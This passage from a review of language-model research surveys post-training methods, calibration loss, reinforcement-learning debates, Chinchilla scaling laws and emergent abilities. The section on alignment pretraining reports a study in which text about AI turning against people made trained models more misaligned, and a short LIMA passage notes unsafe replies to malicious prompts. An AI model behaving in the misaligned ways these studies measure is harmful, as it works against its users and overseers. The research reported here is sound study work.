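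Zhou and colleagues tested whether a few good examples are enough to align a pretrained model. They created LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of these examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the team wrote most of the rest. In 65% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's reply at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%.

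In a separate check of 50 replies, Zhou and colleagues rated half as excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA was less dependable on safety, responding safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts after training that included 13 relevant examples. Perplexity on held-out replies did not track the quality of the model's writing, so the researchers chose which version of the model to keep by hand.

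#### Making an assistant by prompt alone

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their base models token by token. The researchers had the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters write a reply, then checked at each position how the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of a reply.

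This suggested that a prompt could supply the missing style. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
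| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

These results are much better than Askell and colleagues' earlier prompt suggested, but they do not hold everywhere. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models with a standard set of conversations. On the first request, only the Mistral model and the largest Llama 2 performed about as well as their tuned versions, and both had been in the original study. On the follow-up request, replies with URIAL were significantly worse, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

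*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on 1,000 examples from the field being tested, such as school mathematics, with one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. The first did far better in that field. Tuning can therefore change more than style. But a thousand worked problems could hardly teach mathematics from scratch, so they probably helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining.

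The small share of changed tokens may also understate the change in behaviour. The base model was continuing text that the chat model had already started, and a single "However" can change everything after it.

### Tuning makes models overconfident

A base model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, but post-training makes them much less reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on 22,267 factual questions. Tuning increased the gap from 1.7 to 26.4 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8 to 26.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The base models gave most of their wrong answers low probabilities and made confident mistakes on fewer than 0.5% of questions. The tuned models gave many of their invented answers a probability of at least 95%.

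A simple case shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the model instead earns one point for each correct answer, answering with those probabilities earns 0.58 points on average, while always answering A earns 0.70. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%.

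*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. It also reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one supplied by the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses that finding to reduce the overconfidence without retraining.

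The loss of calibration seems to be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on labelled examples restored well-calibrated confidence in a small Qwen model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning on the same data raised accuracy but did not bring a similar improvement in calibration.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

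Since about 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This training greatly improves scores on hard problems, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve problems that their base models could not.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly does not expand a model's reasoning capacity. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and reinforcement learning might change those rates to 95% and zero. The average score with one attempt per problem would then rise from 26% to 47.5%, but with 200 attempts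 per problem the base model would almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model only one.

Among models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

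*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning improves a model at the individual steps of a problem until it can chain them into solutions it could not reach before. A model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, but at 90% per step it succeeds more than a third of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if the problems come in a suitable order.

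Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. The base model in the ten-step example can solve the problem in principle, but someone who stopped at 100 attempts would probably conclude that it could not. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof, and their argument assumes that the numbers of attempts they use, up to about a thousand, are realistic.

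#### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices behind the improvement from reinforcement learning. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, a version of it they had trained with reinforcement learning, and 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each step, both models processed the solution so far. If their top choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice; otherwise, the base model generated the token.

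| Method | Solved per attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, always including its usual opening, "Alright".

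This fits Yue and colleagues' view in that the base model could write nearly all of a correct solution. But it also counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose its likeliest answers more often, because the trained model's choices where the two models disagreed contained something that the base model's did not. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea directly with a sampling method that exaggerates the base model's preferences, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME.

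The mixture also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw is avoidable.

All these experiments used fairly small models and modest training runs. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training, or practice over many steps in an environment, might produce new abilities.

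### Changing what models learn in pretraining

Post-training has to correct habits that a model has already formed, so some researchers have tried to prevent them during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues kept undesirable text in the training data but labelled it. An automatic scorer, standing in for human judgement, rated each passage, and they put a marker before the passage to show whether it was rated good or bad. The model learned both kinds of text, and users could ask for the good kind by starting with its marker. This greatly reduced undesirable output and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Gehman and colleagues had gained little from similar labels for toxicity, but they had added the labels only after pretraining.

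Filtering removes harmful text from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and colleagues listed harmful phrases and deleted any document that a language model was likely to follow with one of them. Models trained on the remaining documents wrote less harmful text but predicted language slightly worse. Reducing toxicity can also make a model worse at handling text from minority groups, because toxic language and mentions of those groups often occur together.

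Pretraining data also contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that turn against people. A model that learns from such text how AI systems behave might behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models' behaviour notably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

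Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Because the models differed in their pretraining text, the experiment is better evidence of a cause than any comparison of finished products. It is less clear how large the effects would be in the leading companies' models, which are much larger and go through far more post-training. Tice and colleagues recommend choosing pretraining data with alignment in mind to supplement post-training.

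## Dividing compute between model size and data, 2022–2026

Before pretraining, developers decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. For two years after 2020, most followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and put nearly all their extra compute into model size. The largest models grew from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but developers still trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

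One of these models was DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, also at DeepMind, argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute. They based this on more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

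### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues first trained models of fixed sizes four times each, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they identified the model with the lowest loss, and then fitted a power law relating the sizes of these models to compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) also compared models trained with the same amount of compute. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, the researchers trained models of many sizes, with larger models processing fewer tokens. Final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest lacked training. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size at each budget and took its lowest point as the best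 size.

Finally, they fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest points of the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Equal-compute valleys | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
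| Parametric law | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the equal-compute analysis on two other datasets, and found parameter exponents of 0.50 for a different set of web pages and 0.53 for computer code. They also tested the two recommendations directly by training two models with 10²¹ operations each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, reached a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, close to that of Kaplan and colleagues.

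### Deriving the optimum from the parametric law

Since C = 6ND, making a model 1% larger at fixed compute means training it on about 1% less text. The larger size lowers the loss by 1% of α × A/N^α, and the missing text raises it by 1% of β × B/D^β. At the best size, the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

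where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of C, and the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, data brings slower progress than size, so a developer has to add data faster than parameters to keep the balance.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to Gopher and to Chinchilla, the model the team trained to test its conclusions.

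| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, as 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's short training added nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, while the extra text lowers it by 0.09. The two runs used the same compute by DeepMind's fuller count, although the simpler 6ND rule gives a somewhat higher figure for Chinchilla.

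### Chinchilla against Gopher

Using the three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end for Chinchilla, partly because a smaller model would have needed more text. They tested Chinchilla on most of the benchmarks that DeepMind had used for Gopher. In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, of which the team used 62, and RACE-h consists of high-school English exams.

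| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 examples | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, few-shot | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA, zero-shot | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, zero-shot | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its average also exceeded the 63.4% that professional forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, over a year later. Its gain on TruthfulQA was an early sign that a model can get better at prediction without repeating more misconceptions. Toxicity hardly changed. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it took much less compute to fine-tune and run.

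The comparison is imperfect, partly because Chinchilla trained on four times as much text and so had more chance of seeing test questions. For this reason, Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its gains in language-modelling tests. They had also changed the optimizer and the tokenizer, and the new optimizer alone lowered the loss. With only two runs at this scale, nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the new balance between model size and data. But a model with a quarter of the parameters would normally be expected to perform much worse, and Chinchilla did better on almost every test.

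Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is N = √(C/120). For GPT-3's training compute, this gives 51 billion parameters, less than a third of its actual size, and one trillion tokens, over three times as many as it was trained on. The rule minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a model can keep learning past 20 tokens per parameter.

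### Why Kaplan and colleagues had advised otherwise

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and had estimated the results of shorter training runs from the loss partway through. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule more than 25% longer than the training run clearly raises the final loss, but they did not show that it changes the best model size.

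Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets, then removed the differences between the two studies one at a time. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

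| Set-up, each building on the last | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay fitted to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

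The largest step came from counting the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for each vocabulary entry. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer out of both N and C, along with the embeddings. The omission hardly affects the totals for a large model, but it leaves out up to 90% of the computation of a very small one. If the best model size really grows 100-fold when compute grows 10,000-fold, the exponent is 0.5. Undercounting the smallest model's size and compute tenfold makes size seem to grow 1,000-fold and compute 100,000-fold, which raises the measured exponent to 0.6.

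In the 2020 study, the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For small models, that was about as long as the optimal training run or longer. They had to train on more tokens than they should have needed just to finish the warm-up, which exaggerated how much data small models need relative to large ones. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

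Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, changed the exponent only slightly. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size closed the rest of the gap, even when the learning rate stayed constant during training. Decay still lowers the loss, and lowers it more in larger runs.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. In the Chinchilla family of models, they found that total parameters were close to

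N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. At 10 million parameters, the embeddings account for another 10 million, while at 10 billion they add only 1%. Pearce and Song put this relation into the parametric law and simulated training runs for models of the sizes used in 2020. Measured without embeddings, the best size grew as C^0.74 to C^0.78, depending on which set of constants they used. They then trained five tiny models, with at most 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

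Pearce and Song did not examine whether the warm-up mattered, but the two studies agree that the schedule was not the main cause and that the faults in the 2020 method distorted results most for small models. Their findings also help explain why Henighan and colleagues, who used the same long warm-up and counting method as the 2020 work, found exponents near 0.7 for images and video.

### Correcting the parametric fit

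Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric law did not quite agree with their other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated that the law implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. To find out why, Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of the original runs from a chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour.

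The published law fitted these runs badly, and its margins of error were far too small. For the exponent of N, the original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that this happened because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped searching too early. Rounding the exponents added further error. At Gopher's compute, the printed exponents give a best size of 32 billion parameters, while the unrounded ones give 40 billion.

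| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

With the new constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51, and the best model for Gopher's compute has 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions. The predicted losses become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. This gap is only half the earlier one, but each further reduction in loss takes more compute under the new law than under the old one. The new law implies that a well-proportioned model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

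Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts listed in the original paper differed by up to 15.2% from those they calculated from the models' dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts. Each time, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only about one token per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute.

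They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor raised or lowered the ratio but kept it constant across scales. Adding the same number to every count, or stretching the differences between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Adding a constant has much the same effect as leaving out embeddings, so this fits the explanation for the 2020 result. The test shows that the conclusion holds despite sizeable errors in the original data. It provides little evidence about other data or other kinds of model, because every fit used the same runs and the same formula.

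### Training far past the optimum

Many developers now deliberately ignore the rule when they train small and medium-sized models. The rule leaves out the compute a model uses after training, which is about 2N operations per token processed.

Under the refitted law, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, could match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it were trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 104 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ operations, but each token in use would take 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations. The smaller model would therefore need less compute overall once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. It would also need half the memory.

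More training data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. As D grows, the third term of the law shrinks towards zero, but the second term, which depends on model size, does not change. According to the law, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss, no matter how much text it was trained on.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
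|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, largest (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3, smallest (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 on about 95 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, but the largest on only about twice as many. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly overtrain their smaller models on purpose, but still often train their largest models, which cost the most to train, near the compute-optimal point.

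### How the best ratio depends on the data

Researchers agree more about the exponents than about the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar exponents for web pages and code, and concluded that the dataset made no difference as long as no text was repeated. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the dataset did matter. On OpenWebText2, which it considered better than its main dataset, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.578, so larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter. DeepSeek attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues used the same dataset and found an exponent of 0.52. They suspected that DeepSeek had run out of fresh text and repeated some of it, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens.

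There is a simple reason to expect some effect of quality, at least on the ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* assumes that both exponents are one third, so that the avoidable loss is c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). The best ratio is then

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

at every scale, and the avoidable loss falls as C^(−1/6). The paper found good agreement with this in the Chinchilla runs and in Farseer, another large collection of training runs. Because of the cube, small differences matter. If cleaner text lowered c_D by 10%, the best ratio would drop by 27%, from 20 to about 15.

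The best ratio of tokens to parameters can be very different for data other than ordinary text. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of events from medical records. Its developers repeated the equal-compute analysis and found exponents close to the Chinchilla values, 0.52 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens, but the best ratio was 70 to 80 tokens per parameter.

A token of medical history differs from a token of English, and the length of an English token depends on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another averages five, 20 tokens per parameter means 80 bytes per parameter with the first and 100 with the second. The ratios of tokens to parameters and bytes to parameters therefore can't both stay fixed when the tokenizer changes. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) fits the best amount of data in bytes, with the tokenizer's compression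 as a separate variable.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also change with scale. *Skaling* (2026) estimated it from the Farseer runs without assuming a formula, by finding where a 1% increase in model size and a 1% increase in data would lower the loss equally. The best ratio fell as compute grew. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the compute covered by the data, this approach gave 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs gave about 380. Fits that look similar within the range of the data can evidently lead to very different choices of model size beyond it.

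### Lessons on fitting

Researchers had treated many choices in fitting scaling laws as minor details. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws and warned that the choice of equation, training set-up or fitting method can change a study's conclusions, including the best ratio of data to model size. Researchers have since measured several of these effects in work published in 2026.

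#### Valleys that are not parabolas

The equal-compute method is probably the most popular of the three, but Czech and colleagues showed that it can give wrong answers even with perfect data. The loss curve at a given budget is symmetrical only if α equals β. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the fitted parabola's minimum is slightly off the true one. The shift is the same at every budget, so the method gets the exponent right but every recommended size wrong by the same factor. With the published Chinchilla constants, the error is 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size.

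Those errors are small, but real experiments add others, such as when the sampled model sizes are not centred on the valley's minimum. Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's data for Llama 3 from a published chart. When extrapolated to the compute of the largest model, the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the parametric law. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The waste is modest for such a large error in the ratio because the valley is nearly flat around its minimum.

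They recommend fitting the parametric law directly, and offer a way to avoid the kind of failure that Besiroglu and colleagues had uncovered. Once α and β are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary regression can find all three. The program searches over only α and β instead of all five constants.

#### Runs that all have the same ratio

A study that trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter cannot tell the effect of size from the effect of data. If D is always 20N and the exponents are equal, the law becomes

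L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

Any values of A and B that give the same total in the brackets fit equally well, but they imply different best ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) applied a test for this problem to 24 published study designs, and 13 failed.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, trained models of different sizes at the same ratio of data to parameters. The loss curves matched almost exactly after the team rescaled the losses and measured time as a fraction of the whole run. This works if the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, are both proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Every point along a run, not only the last, can then help to fit the law. Bu and colleagues used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the whole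 loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. A developer can use such a curve to check whether a large run is on course, but not to choose the ratio.

#### Badly tuned small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning makes small experiments unreliable. Many researchers had concluded that such experiments, though they take little compute, were too unreliable to be worth running. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get accurate predictions.

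Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Equally light tuning at every size will therefore hurt the small models' results most and give the wrong scaling slope, much as happened in 2020.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters, with and without the embeddings, and found that each gave a reasonable law. They looked at how well a law predicts the loss, and a law can do that well even if its exponents give the wrong model size. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict that of Porian and colleagues, who found that counting the last layer made the biggest difference.

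## Predicting abilities from scale, 2022–2026

A developer can forecast a large model's loss from small training runs, but users care more about whether the model will solve equations or write working programs, and regulators care more about whether it could help with something dangerous. In 2022, researchers reported that many such abilities do not improve smoothly as the loss falls, which started a dispute about whether anyone can predict them.

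### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on such an ability stay at the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise steeply.

One of their examples is an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models built for conversation, jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, the set of exams in 57 subjects, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

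When a model fails at a task, a larger model may still succeed. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed on WiC, the test of word meanings, because it processes text only from left to right. PaLM processes text the same way, but it scored above chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters.

If the jumps are real, researchers cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do by testing smaller ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues thought that better training data might lower the thresholds. They also noticed that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where the scores were still flat.

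### Writing out the steps

Some ways of prompting also seemed to work only with models above a certain size. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the examples in few-shot prompts so that each one showed the steps to its answer. For a question about three boxes of six eggs, with two eggs broken, the example might give "3 × 6 = 18, 18 − 2 = 16, the answer is 16" instead of only "16". The model then writes out steps for the new question too, and can use each step when it predicts the next.

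The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, with eight examples in the prompt.

| Model | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion parameters | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense. Larger models made fewer mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

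To test whether the gain came merely from the extra computation that extra tokens allow, the team had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer. It solved 6.4% of the problems, about the same as with no steps. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either (6.1%), so the model needed to write the actual steps before its answer. Doing so helped little on problems that took a single step.

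Wei, Wang and colleagues put the threshold at about 100 billion parameters, although PaLM had already tripled its score at 62 billion. Parameter count has since proved a poor guide to ability. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied in 2026 could solve some AIME competition problems.

### How a score can hide gradual progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10:

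| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% is a large improvement, but it barely changes the score for complete answers. On a 100-question test, a model with 50% per-token accuracy would most likely score zero. The score rises sharply as per-token accuracy goes from 80% to 95%, although the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

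The same calculation connects accuracy to loss. Since p is e^−loss, where the loss is the average over the answer's tokens,

−ln(accuracy) = 10 × loss

If the loss on the answer follows a power law, so does −ln(accuracy), even when accuracy seems to jump suddenly. This is an approximation, because real tokens are not independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the measure used, starting with GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became steady improvement. With enough test questions to measure very low accuracy, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, an exact match with the target answer or the choice of the right option.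 That figure alone is weak evidence, since it depends on how many tasks use those measures. But LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks also disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

Users may still care about the all-or-nothing score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The argument is useful in practice because it suggests forecasting a jump by extrapolating the smooth quantity and then converting it into accuracy.

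Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose scaling up a model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 5%, but raises that of a wrong option from 1% to 6%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than before.

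### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets at regular intervals during training. At the same loss, models of different sizes had almost the same scores. This is consistent with the results of LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more text.

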